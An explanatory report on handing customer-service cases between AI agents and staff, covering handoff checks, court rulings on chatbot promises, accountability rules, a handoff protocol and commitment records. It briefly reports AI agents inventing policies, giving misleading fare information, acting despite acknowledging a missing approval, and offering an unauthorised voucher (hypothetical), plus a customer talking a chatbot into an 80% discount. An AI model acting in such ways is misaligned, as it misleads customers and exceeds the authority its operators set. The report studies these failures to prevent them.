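- What have you assumed without checking?

Each answer from the AI agent should link to a message or system entry, because the answer is an AI-written summary and may repeat an error in the note. If the agent's session has closed, the employee has to look in the record instead.

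The employee then repeats the main points to the customer. In the refund case, they might write: "I can see that your coffee machine still doesn't heat after the reset, and that we'll refund the $400 once we've checked your photo. You'd like us to waive the $30 collection fee. Is that right, and have I missed anything?"

This message lets the customer confirm the story without telling it again, and the final question may reveal something the note omitted. The message also repeats the condition along with the promise, so the customer doesn't think the refund is certain. The employee should leave out guesses about the cause of the fault. If the customer remembers a different promise, the employee should check the chat before agreeing or arguing.

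Because accepting a case makes the employee responsible for it, they also need to be able to refuse. Good reasons include:

- They do not have the authority or the system access for the next step, such as waiving the fee.
- They cannot find out whether a payment has already gone through.
- The note and the log disagree about a promise, and they have no way to settle it.
- They will be off duty when a promised action is due, and no colleague has agreed to do it.

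An employee who refuses a case should tell the customer why there is a delay and stay in the chat until someone else accepts it. Sending the customer back to the AI agent would restart the problem. The software should require a reason for each refusal, because some employees may refuse cases to avoid angry customers. Employees may also check their understanding less carefully in those chats, since Alibaba's workers put less effort into late escalations.

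### Whether the check is worth the time

Suppose the receiver takes 45 seconds to read the note and confirm the main points, and a customer takes three minutes to explain everything again. The check saves time on average if it spares more than one in four customers (45/180) from repeating the story. A business can replace these invented figures with timings from its own chats.

Hospital timings suggest that the extra time is small but not always zero. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient with I-PASS and 2.4 without it, not a significant difference. In the Argentine trial, the time per patient rose from 6.0 to 7.3 minutes, although the full session took no longer.

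A chat system can hide some of the delay by showing the employee the note while the customer is still in the queue. A short pause may not hurt much, since customers in the Harvard experiment became suspicious when an agent replied very quickly after a bot had failed. The check can also prevent mistakes far worse than a 45-second delay, such as a second $400 refund, so it can be worthwhile even if few customers would have had to repeat themselves. The employee can skip the check for a question about opening hours.

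### When the receiver is an AI agent

An AI agent can read the full record in seconds, so the time this takes matters much less. A chatbot can send the customer the same confirming message an employee would. But an accurate summary from an AI agent is poor evidence that it will act correctly. In the supplier example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the receiver acknowledged that the approval was missing and still asked to send the document.

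A better test is to ask the agent to decide what to do. Before the back-office agent can use the payment tool, software could require it to state its next action, any action it must not take, and what it is waiting for. In the refund case, it should answer that it will ask the returns team for a decision, that it must not pay the refund, and that it is waiting for the result of the photo check. The software should check these answers against the shop's systems, because the handoff note may be wrong. An agent that answers correctly may still act wrongly a few steps later, so the payment system also needs to block the refund itself.

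The shop can also test an AI agent on hundreds of old cases before it handles a live one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that receivers should apply what they know, so some tests could add a complication, such as a customer who demands the money today. Others should include a photo that the returns team has already approved, to check that the agent also pays when it should.

The back-office agent has no contact with the customer, so it needs a named employee it can ask to correct the note. It also needs a way to refuse the case if the note and the log conflict. The refusal should go to that employee, because another AI agent with the same note and log would face the same conflict.

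## Working out whether the business is bound by what an AI or an employee promised

A receiver can understand a case and still dislike what an earlier agent promised. Suppose the shop's AI agent had told the customer "We will refund your $400" without mentioning the photo check. The employee who takes over wants to add that condition and needs to know whether the shop still can.

If a statement by an AI or an employee forms part of a contract, a court can make the business honour it or pay the customer what it was worth. If the statement was misleading but not part of a contract, the court may order the business to compensate the customer for what they lost by believing it. In some countries a consumer organisation can also stop the business from repeating the statement, but the customer gets nothing from this. Courts have so far decided few cases about chatbots.

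### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept requests after the trip.

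The same day, Moffatt phoned the airline to ask how large the discount might be. A representative said each flight would cost about $380 (all amounts in this case are Canadian). There is no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule on late claims. Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto that day for $794.98 and a return flight on 16 November for $845.38, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

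Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

The phone call was probably the best chance to catch the mistake. The decision does not mention whether the representative knew about the chat, but a representative who had seen it could have corrected the 90-day rule before Moffatt spent any more money. Instead, Moffatt had a rule from the chatbot and a price from the representative, which together looked like a complete offer.

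The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot.
- It made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
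- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.
- The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been just as remarkable if an employee had given the information by phone.

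### Compensation for relying on the chatbot

The tribunal set out to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading statement. It compared the price of the tickets with the price at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges:

$1,630.36 − $979.48 = $650.88

With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The $380 fare behind the calculation came from Moffatt's account of the phone call, which the tribunal accepted because the airline offered no other figure. (The sum contains two $10 slips, both at Moffatt's expense. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, and the individual items for the reduced fares add up to $969.48, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

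The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's statement. It did not enforce the statement as a contract, though the case is commonly read as making the airline honor it, as in the headline of the law firm Manatt's summary, *AI Gone Wild: Airline Has to Honor a Refund Policy Its Chatbot Fabricated*. The two approaches give similar amounts in this case because the tribunal used the reduced fare to measure the loss.

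Enforcing a promise and compensating the customer for relying on it could lead to very different payments. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises a $400 refund for a machine that does not qualify, and the customer spends $25 on packaging to send it back. The shop would owe $400 under the first approach and $25 under the second. A customer who had not acted on the promise would get nothing under the second approach.

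Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, regrets that the decision explains so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and it apparently did not rely on any disclaimer. Sookman thinks a business could defend itself by showing how it had trained and tested a chatbot, even if one answer was wrong. He also cites a report that Air Canada's chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case fits with older decisions about ordinary programmed computers, such as an American decision that held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal issued by its computer. The Air Canada decision would then offer little guidance on how much testing a modern AI agent needs.

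### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case widely reported in January 2026, though CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the judgment to December 2025. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang then showed it the university's own admissions information. The app admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

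The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer, according to Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a Chinese report on the case:

1. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the developer's agent, representative or messenger.
2. The developer had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
3. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
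4. Nothing suggested that the developer had ever agreed to be bound by what the app generated.

Liang's claim of being misled also failed. The court required proof of fault and found none, because the developer had displayed clear warnings and used common methods to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up information before answering. Liang claimed to have missed a chance to apply to the university but gave no evidence of it.

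| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Hangzhou ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Chatbot on an airline's website, answering questions about that airline's fares | General-purpose app, answering a question about somebody else's university |
| Authorisation | The airline was responsible for all the information on its website | The developer had not authorised the app to make promises for it |
| Reliance | Moffatt booked two flights | The false information did not affect Liang's decisions |
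| Warnings | Air Canada apparently relied on none | On the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat |
| Loss | $650.88 | None proved |

Even after the ruling, a promise from an AI agent might still bind a business in China. The first reason applies to all AI, but the other three depend on the circumstances. A shop that sets up an AI agent to tell customers about their refunds is using it to communicate the shop's decisions. A customer also has much better grounds for believing that a shop will refund a $400 coffee machine than that an app will pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer.

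### Apparent authority

Businesses mostly act through other people, so the law has long had rules for when one of those people promises too much. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains the main kinds of authority. Express authority is what the business has told someone they may do. Implied authority is what follows from their position, from custom or from the task. Apparent (or ostensible) authority exists when the business's own words or conduct lead a customer to believe that someone may act for it, and the customer reasonably relies on that. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that if someone openly acting for a business has actual authority (express or implied) or apparent authority, the resulting contract is between the customer and the business.

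Apparent authority has to come from the business, so a caller who only claims to work for the shop cannot bind it. But a limit that appears only in the shop's internal instructions doesn't protect the shop, because the customer has never seen it. Under the handoff note in the refund case, the back-office agent may not change the amount. That limit helps control the agent, but it would be a poor answer to a customer who had been promised something else in the shop's own chat.

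Lawyers disagree about whether software can be an agent in this sense. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that a bot must be a tool because it cannot consent to act for anyone, but that its actions bind the business in either case. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, takes a similar view. Its example, recounted in McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), is a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from a shop on credit. The owner still has to pay for the beer when the dog starts making trips of its own. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), however, considers it uncertain how the established rules will adapt to AI that learns and acts autonomously.

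Whether a promise came from an AI or an employee makes little difference to the customer. It matters more inside the business, because a human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent who spends $50 too much and has to pay the difference. An AI agent has no money, so the loss has to fall on the business, the customer or possibly the software's supplier.

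Here is how apparent authority might apply to promises in the refund case. The last three rows are new, and a court could see any of them differently.

| Promise | What the shop has led the customer to believe | Is it the shop's promise? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent offers $400 once the shop has checked the photo | The agent handles faulty products in the shop's own chat | Yes, with the condition |
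| The employee waives the $30 fee, although only a manager may do so | The employee can settle the case | Probably, unless the customer knew about the limit |
| A contractor who answers the shop's phone line waives the fee | The caller has reached the shop | Probably |
| The courier who collects the machine offers $50 for the inconvenience | The courier is there to collect a parcel | Probably not |
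| The chatbot offers $4,000 for the $400 machine | The chatbot answers questions about refunds | Probably not, because the amount is obviously wrong |

A contractor's promise binds the business whenever an employee's would, because customers can't see who has an employment contract. The workers in the Alibaba experiment, for instance, were all freelancers, but their customers were dealing with Taobao.

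A handoff doesn't cancel an earlier promise. If the AI agent had apparent authority on Monday, the shop can't escape the promise by passing the case to an employee with less authority on Tuesday. A handoff may also create apparent authority. When an AI agent writes "I can't waive the fee, but I'm transferring you to a colleague who can", the customer hears from the shop's own system that the colleague is allowed to waive it. A handoff can also remove apparent authority. If the employee clearly tells the customer that only the returns team can change the refund, the customer would have little reason to believe a chatbot that offered a larger one the next day.

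Apparent authority determines whose promise it is, but not whether a court will enforce it. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, a promise usually becomes a contract only if the other party gives something in return. The customer might argue that they agreed to the collection because it was free. Otherwise, they may need to show that they relied on the promise and were worse off as a result.

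### When a promise is too vague to enforce

*Smith v. Substack*, a case in federal court in California, shows how difficult that can be. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reproduces much of the decision. Smith had sent the publishing platform Substack between twenty and thirty emails and received no answer. Its chatbot then repeatedly assured Smith that Substack responds to all complaints. Substack still didn't respond, and Smith sued.

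Smith relied on promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise enforceable when someone has reasonably acted on it and suffered as a result. The court dismissed the claim for two reasons. The chatbot had not said how or when Substack would respond, so the court could not tell when the promise had been broken. Smith also had not described any substantial effort or expense from relying on the promise. A police complaint that Smith filed and later withdrew was not enough.

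The promised Friday call in the refund case would pass the first test because it has a deadline. It would probably fail the second, because a customer who waits by the phone for an evening has lost something, but hardly enough for a lawsuit. Many customer service promises are like this, and a business that keeps them usually does so for reasons other than the law, such as wanting to keep the customer.

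### Rules on electronic agents

For a quarter of a century, legislation in most of the United States has ruled out the argument that no contract exists because no person saw what the software agreed to. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, an "electronic agent" can form a contract with an individual, or with another electronic agent even if nobody reviewed what they did. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, ordinary law determines the contract's terms.

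The act prevents the shop from objecting that software wrote the message, but contract law still determines whether "We will refund your $400" was a promise, and on what conditions. An explanation of the act on file with the Alaska Legislature stresses that it is not a general contracting statute.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) goes further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they have no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The shop would thus be responsible for its AI agent's offer even if another company had built and hosted the agent, though the shop might have a claim against that company. The shop could not avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.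 Attribution does not settle liability, which the Model Law leaves to other law.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, a customer may not rely on an automated action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew or should have known that the business did not expect it. The $4,000 refund would probably meet both conditions. A waiver of the $30 fee would not, because shops often waive small fees. The second condition is the important one for customer service, because it means a business cannot escape an ordinary-looking promise just by proving that its software malfunctioned.

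Businesses that buy from each other can agree on such matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May draft.

### California's AB 316

California has also ruled out the defence that the AI acted by itself. The governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025. It applies to anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used. The defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

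The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) used Air Canada as its example but acknowledged that no defendant had ever succeeded with this defence, so the law is preventive. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system, but the final text largely addresses that concern by listing the evidence it permits.

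In the refund case, AB 316 would stop the shop from arguing that its AI agent had decided by itself to promise $400. The law does not give customers a new right to compensation. The customer would still have to prove the rest of the claim, and the shop could still argue that the promise had caused no loss.

### Decisions and incidents of 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists. A consumer association had sued under unfair competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and prohibited the false claims. Aesthetify had quickly reprogrammed the chatbot after the complaint, which the court took as proof that the company had enough control over it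 to be responsible. The decision was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

The Hamm court also rejected the idea that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check the answers. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they expect machines to make fewer errors. It left open whether leading questions from the user would have changed the result. The court in Hangzhou thought people should not take a generated promise so seriously. The two cases involve different claims and services, but they show judges can disagree about what an ordinary customer believes.

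Later that month a Munich court held a search engine operator responsible for AI-written overviews that falsely linked two publishers to fraud (LG München I, 2026). The ruling supports the general idea that operators are responsible for what their AI writes, but it does not deal with promises to customers.

DLA Piper suggests that courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable (liable even without fault) for their chatbots' statements. That goes somewhat beyond the decisions. The tribunal in *Moffatt* required negligence, although it found it on little evidence, and the Hamm case was about stopping a misleading practice, not compensating a customer. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026, and *Smith v. Substack* at least shows that a customer can lose.

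Some mistakes never reach a court. In April 2025 an AI support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told a developer that each subscription worked on only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* recounts that the bot had made up the policy. The policy was a restriction rather than a promise, but it could also have caused a loss, for example if a customer had bought a second subscription.

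### Should businesses have to keep these promises?

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that a business should be bound by what its chatbot promises, because the business is best placed to prevent the harm. It chooses the chatbot, decides what it may do and can monitor it, whereas customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. If businesses could disown the promises, they would save money on staff while their customers paid for the errors. Hinojosa also objects to general disclaimers, since a business that presents a chatbot as its official support channel is inviting people to believe it.

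The main argument against liability is that it will discourage businesses from using AI or make them spend too much on precautions. Xiao Wan, a judge of the Hangzhou court, similarly warns in Song and Wu's report of a chilling effect if the law is too strict while the technology is still developing. This is a serious concern for a general-purpose app, whose developer can't check every possible answer about every university. It is much weaker for a shop, which knows its own refund policy and can have software check any promise of money before the customer sees it.

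Customers can also manipulate an AI agent. Hinojosa describes a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to grant a discount, which eventually reached 80%, and then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, but if it is accurate, making the owner honour the discount would have rewarded the customer for obtaining a price they should have known the business didn't want to offer. That is a good reason to have an exception like Article 8, but it doesn't justify letting businesses disown ordinary promises to people who asked an ordinary question.

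Compensating customers only for what they lost by relying on a false promise avoids windfalls, but it gives businesses little reason to fix a chatbot when each customer loses only an hour or a few dollars. Moffatt had clear evidence and a loss of several hundred dollars, and still waited 15 months from the first application to the decision. Most people would give up if only a $30 fee were at stake. The better rule would hold a business to any promise that a reasonable customer would have believed, and limit compensation to reliance losses only when the business could not do what its agent had promised.

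### What an employee can still correct

An employee who discovers a mistaken promise should first read its exact words in the record, because the handoff note may have changed them, and then find out what the customer has done since. If the customer has not relied on the promise and it has not become part of a contract, the business can usually correct it with little more than an apology. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, June 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too generous. In common-law countries, a business can generally withdraw an offer before the customer accepts it, though it may lose the customer.

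Once a customer has relied on a wrong statement, correcting it can affect only later decisions. If the Air Canada representative had explained the rule on late claims before Moffatt booked, Moffatt could have decided not to fly. By February 2023 both flights were long over, so admitting the mistake could help only later customers. The employee should still tell the customer at once not to spend more money relying on the wrong statement, even if the business hasn't yet decided whether to pay.

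If the shop offers a voucher or makes another goodwill gesture, the employee should also record whether the customer accepted it and whether it was meant to settle the dispute. Air Canada had offered Moffatt a $200 coupon and wanted to deduct it from the damages. The tribunal refused because Moffatt said they had never accepted it and the airline had no evidence that they had.

In the case where the AI agent left out the photo check, the employee can probably still ask for a photo if the customer has only waited for the money. A photo takes a minute and lets the shop confirm the fault. But if the customer threw the machine away after reading that the refund was certain, the shop can no longer reasonably insist on a photo, and the employee should get the $400 approved without one.

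## Naming who answers for the case and for each promise

The law can make the shop liable for the $400, but it doesn't determine which employee has to get it paid.

Suppose one manager runs the shop's AI agents, another runs the support staff, and a contractor answers the telephones. Nobody calls the customer by the end of Friday. The first manager can show that the back-office agent paid the right amount, and the second can show a note that mentions the call. When the customer rings on Saturday to complain, the contractor answers within a minute and promises to pass the message on. All three have met their targets, though the customer still hasn't received the call.

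*Forget about handoffs. The future is jazz*, a blog post about customer service, describes this split between managers as the usual arrangement and concludes that nobody answers for the customer's experience. It gives no figures, but the split is easy to explain because businesses tend to buy AI as software and hire people as staff.

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes giving every AI agent a business owner and a technical owner. A one-page charter would name the human owner, list what the agent may and may not do, and explain how to shut it down. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper includes no field study. It would give the shop someone to answer for the back-office agent's behaviour, but that person looks after thousands of payments and is unlikely to notice one customer waiting for a call.

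### Three rules for who answers

A business could decide that the receiver takes over everything on accepting a case, that each sender stays responsible for its own promises, or that one case owner answers from start to finish. A case owner has to be a named person, so the employee in the refund case is called Maria from here on. After Maria passes the refund to the back-office agent, the three rules give different answers:

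| Promise | Receiver takes over everything | Senders keep their own promises | One case owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 once the photo passes the check | Back-office agent | The first AI agent, whose session has closed | Maria |
| No $30 collection fee | Back-office agent | Maria | Maria |
| Call by Friday | Back-office agent, which cannot make calls | Maria | Maria |

When the receiver takes over everything, it is always clear who answers for the case, and the sender can leave. This suits hospitals, but it fails when the receiver can do less than the sender, as with an agent that only makes payments. It also lets senders promise too much, because someone else has to keep those promises, and gives receivers a reason to refuse any case that comes with promises.

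Keeping the sender responsible for their promises encourages people to promise carefully, and the person who made a promise knows best what they meant by it. But the sender may be on holiday, or may be software that can't explain what it promised or fix a problem. A customer with promises from three agents would also have to chase each agent separately.

When a case has a named owner, the customer and the staff know whom to ask. Alibaba's experiment used a version of this rule, making one worker responsible for each of the AI agent's chats. The main weakness is that the owner may be held responsible for things they can't influence. Colleagues may also become careless if they know the owner will fix whatever goes wrong.

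A chain that includes both people and software works best with a case owner for the whole case and a named agent to carry out each promise. Receivers still take over the work when they accept it, but ownership moves only when another person accepts it by name. If Maria goes off duty on Thursday, her colleague Tom has to accept both the case and the Friday call. Chats that no employee has joined also need an owner, and the supervisor on duty is the obvious choice.

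### When AI agents delegate to each other

The same question arises when one AI agent gives part of its work to another. Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent is accountable for the whole task it accepted, including any part it subcontracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A holds B liable for C's failure, and B then seeks compensation from C. This makes sense between companies that have contracts and money, but if all three agents are programs belonging to the shop, it only shifts blame from one program to another.

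They also suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains. These are set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens downstream or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. An AI agent can accept liability only if a company, such as its supplier, agrees to bear it, so the shop's own agents should stop and ask. For instance, the back-office agent would go back to Maria if it needed another agent to send the money in a way she had not approved.

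*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, an owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and can revoke the permission early. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent can pass a narrower version of its authority to another agent, and a business can limit how many times that authority is passed on. Under such a scheme, each agent has less authority than the one before it, while a human owner still answers for the result.

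*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) instead divides accountability among the agents. If αⱼ is the share of a decision passed to agent j, that agent's weight is everything passed down to it, multiplied by the part it keeps:

wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last agent in the chain keeps everything that reaches it. Suppose Maria passes 80% of a decision to the back-office agent, which passes half of its share to a payment agent. Each of the two agents then has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. (The paper states that the weights always add up to one, but here they add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the part Maria kept, which the formula leaves out.)

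Such weights might help an investigator decide where to look first, although someone has to choose the percentages. They are a poor basis for dealing with a customer, who needs one person to fix the whole problem. The formula also lets people reduce their own share to zero by delegating everything to software.

Even a complete log only establishes what happened, so the business still has to decide in advance who answers for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks who is accountable when one agent deletes a file at another's request, and recommends logging the calling agent, the task, the authorization, the time and the outcome. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a log may record which agent acted but not which agent started the task.

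### How the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol records a handoff

The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), which the company Brightbeam AI released in June 2026, gives a business a standard way to record who has taken over what. People and AI agents share a workspace, and a service called the Coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules. A handoff works as follows:

1. The sender proposes the handoff, listing the tasks and the intended receiver and adding a note about their status, next steps and any blockers.
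2. The receiver accepts.
3. The Coordinator reassigns the tasks and adds the event to a log that participants can extend but not edit.

The Coordinator must save the reassignment and the log entry together, so that no task can be reassigned without a record. Each entry can also contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes tampering detectable. Businesses that need stronger proof can require signatures.

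Shahid and colleagues illustrate this with a support team whose Asia-Pacific shift leader hands three tickets to the European shift. One needs no action, one is with the legal team, and the third has an AI-written draft that quotes an outdated shipping policy. The handoff note includes a warning not to approve that draft. In a chat channel, the warning could have been missed among 200 other messages.

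The example also has two weaknesses a shop should avoid copying. The shift leader hands the tickets to a group, and the sample search looks for an acceptance from that group, so the record may not name the person who took them on. The warning is in free text, where it is easy to overlook, as a promise to a customer would be. CHAP stores any content a business gives it but has no standard field for commitments. It also cannot prevent someone from accepting a handoff without reading the note. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for approvals.

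There is no evidence yet on how well the protocol works in practice. Brightbeam has published two versions of the software, in different programming languages, and both pass the same technical tests. The paper gives twelve workplace cases as illustrations and lists trials with real organisations as future work. AIODP's report on the release, *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026), names no business that uses the protocol. For now, a shop could add the protocol's separate steps for proposing and accepting a handoff to its existing helpdesk.

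### A record for each commitment

A handoff note describes a case at one moment, and each new note replaces the last. Promises therefore need their own record, which stays with the case until the shop has kept, changed or withdrawn each one. The record below is for the refund case, with Maria as case owner. The spending limit and the target date are invented.

| Field | Refund | Collection fee | Phone call |
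|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised | AI agent, Monday | Maria, Monday | Maria, Monday |
| What | $400 for the coffee machine | No $30 fee for this collection | A call to the customer |
| On what authority | The agent may offer refunds on faulty machines, subject to a photo check | Employees may waive fees of up to $50 | Employees may arrange their own calls |
| By when | No date promised. Target: two working days after the photo check | When the courier collects the machine | Friday, after 5 p.m. |
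| Subject to which condition | The returns team records that the photo shows the fault | None | None. Call even if the refund is still pending |
| Who must carry it out | Returns team checks the photo, back-office agent pays | Back-office agent pays the refund without deducting the fee | Maria, or Tom once he has accepted |
| How the customer is told | Message with the payment reference | Confirmed in Monday's chat | The call itself, or a message beforehand if the time has to change |

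Filling in the record shows that nobody told the customer when the refund would arrive. The shop can set its own target date, but the customer may be expecting the money tomorrow, so Maria should mention the date when she calls. The table also shows that the call doesn't depend on the refund. Otherwise Maria might put off calling because she has no news, while the customer waits to hear from her.

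The entry for who made a promise must show whether it was a person or software. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents' activity from humans'. They recommend giving each agent its own identity instead of letting it use a shared account or an employee's login. If the first AI agent had used Maria's login, the record would show that she promised a refund she had never discussed.

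### Promises that a later AI agent has to know about

After the first AI agent left the chat, Maria waived the fee and promised the call. If the chatbot that answers on Saturday can access only the earlier AI conversation, its context will include the $400 but nothing Maria added. The shop should store commitments under the customer's account and have every agent, human or AI, read the open ones before replying.

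The most important promises to record are exceptions to normal policy, because an AI agent that has lost a promise will usually follow the standard rules. This does little harm if the promise matched those rules, but the chatbot would contradict Maria about the $30 fee. The same applies to an agreement not to do something, such as suggest another reset.

Promises made by phone are the easiest to lose because they may leave no text. An employee or contractor should enter each one and read it back to the customer before ending the call. In a chat, software can draft the entry for the employee to confirm. When an AI agent makes a promise, the software should send the message only after it has created the entry.

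The chatbot also needs instructions on what it may do about a commitment. If the call is overdue, it can apologise and alert Maria, or whoever has replaced her as case owner. It shouldn't set a new date on Maria's behalf, since that would create another promise she doesn't know about. The helpdesk should prevent the case from being marked as solved while any commitment is open, so that the customer's next message reaches the case owner.

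### When a promise went beyond the agent's authority

Suppose the first AI agent had also offered a $60 voucher for the inconvenience, which it wasn't authorized to do. The shop may still be bound by the offer, so whoever discovers the problem shouldn't tell the customer that the offer is void. They should pause the voucher and tell the customer when to expect an answer.

The case owner then takes it to someone with the authority to decide. That person can approve the voucher as an exception, agree on an alternative with the customer, or withdraw the offer if the shop isn't bound by it. The record should keep the original wording and add the decision, who made it and why. CHAP helps here because it can link a new version of a decision to the old one and mark whether the change only reworded it or replaced it.

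Approving one voucher should not raise the agent's limit. The agent's business owner has to find out why the agent could make the offer, since it may be making the same offer to other customers.

Small promises may not be worth a manager's time. If a review takes half an hour at $40 an hour, it costs $20. If managers withdraw one offer in five, reviewing a $60 voucher saves an average of $12, and a review saves more than it costs only for vouchers above $100. For smaller ones, the shop could let case owners approve the promise themselves and report it, so that the agent's owner still learns of the fault.

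It is better to get approval before the customer hears anything. In Shahid and colleagues' example of a refund case, a reviewer wants to give a larger goodwill credit than one person may approve. Two colleagues vote for it, another agent issues the credit, and only then does the customer get the final reply. An AI agent can also decline to decide a matter that exceeds its authority and record that reason. It could then tell the customer, "I'll ask whether we can offer a voucher, and you'll have an answer by tomorrow." The shop would have to keep that promise too, but doing so would cost much less.

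### Blaming the nearest person

A named case owner risks being blamed for the failures of a system they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with its filters and the operators couldn't see the information they needed in the control room.

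The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to an escalation in customer service. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot passed control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated planes. They misread the situation, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The pilot was therefore the only part of the system that could officially have failed. A support team can make the same mistake if it counts every escalation as a success for the AI agent and assigns the customer's bad rating to the employee who took over.

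The argument holds even if the person is partly to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver may have been watching a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. The driver may well deserve part of the blame, but other people had decided to switch off the automatic braking and to rely on someone staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

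Elish also gives an example in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiries. A business can likewise reconstruct what happened in a case before it discusses anyone's performance.

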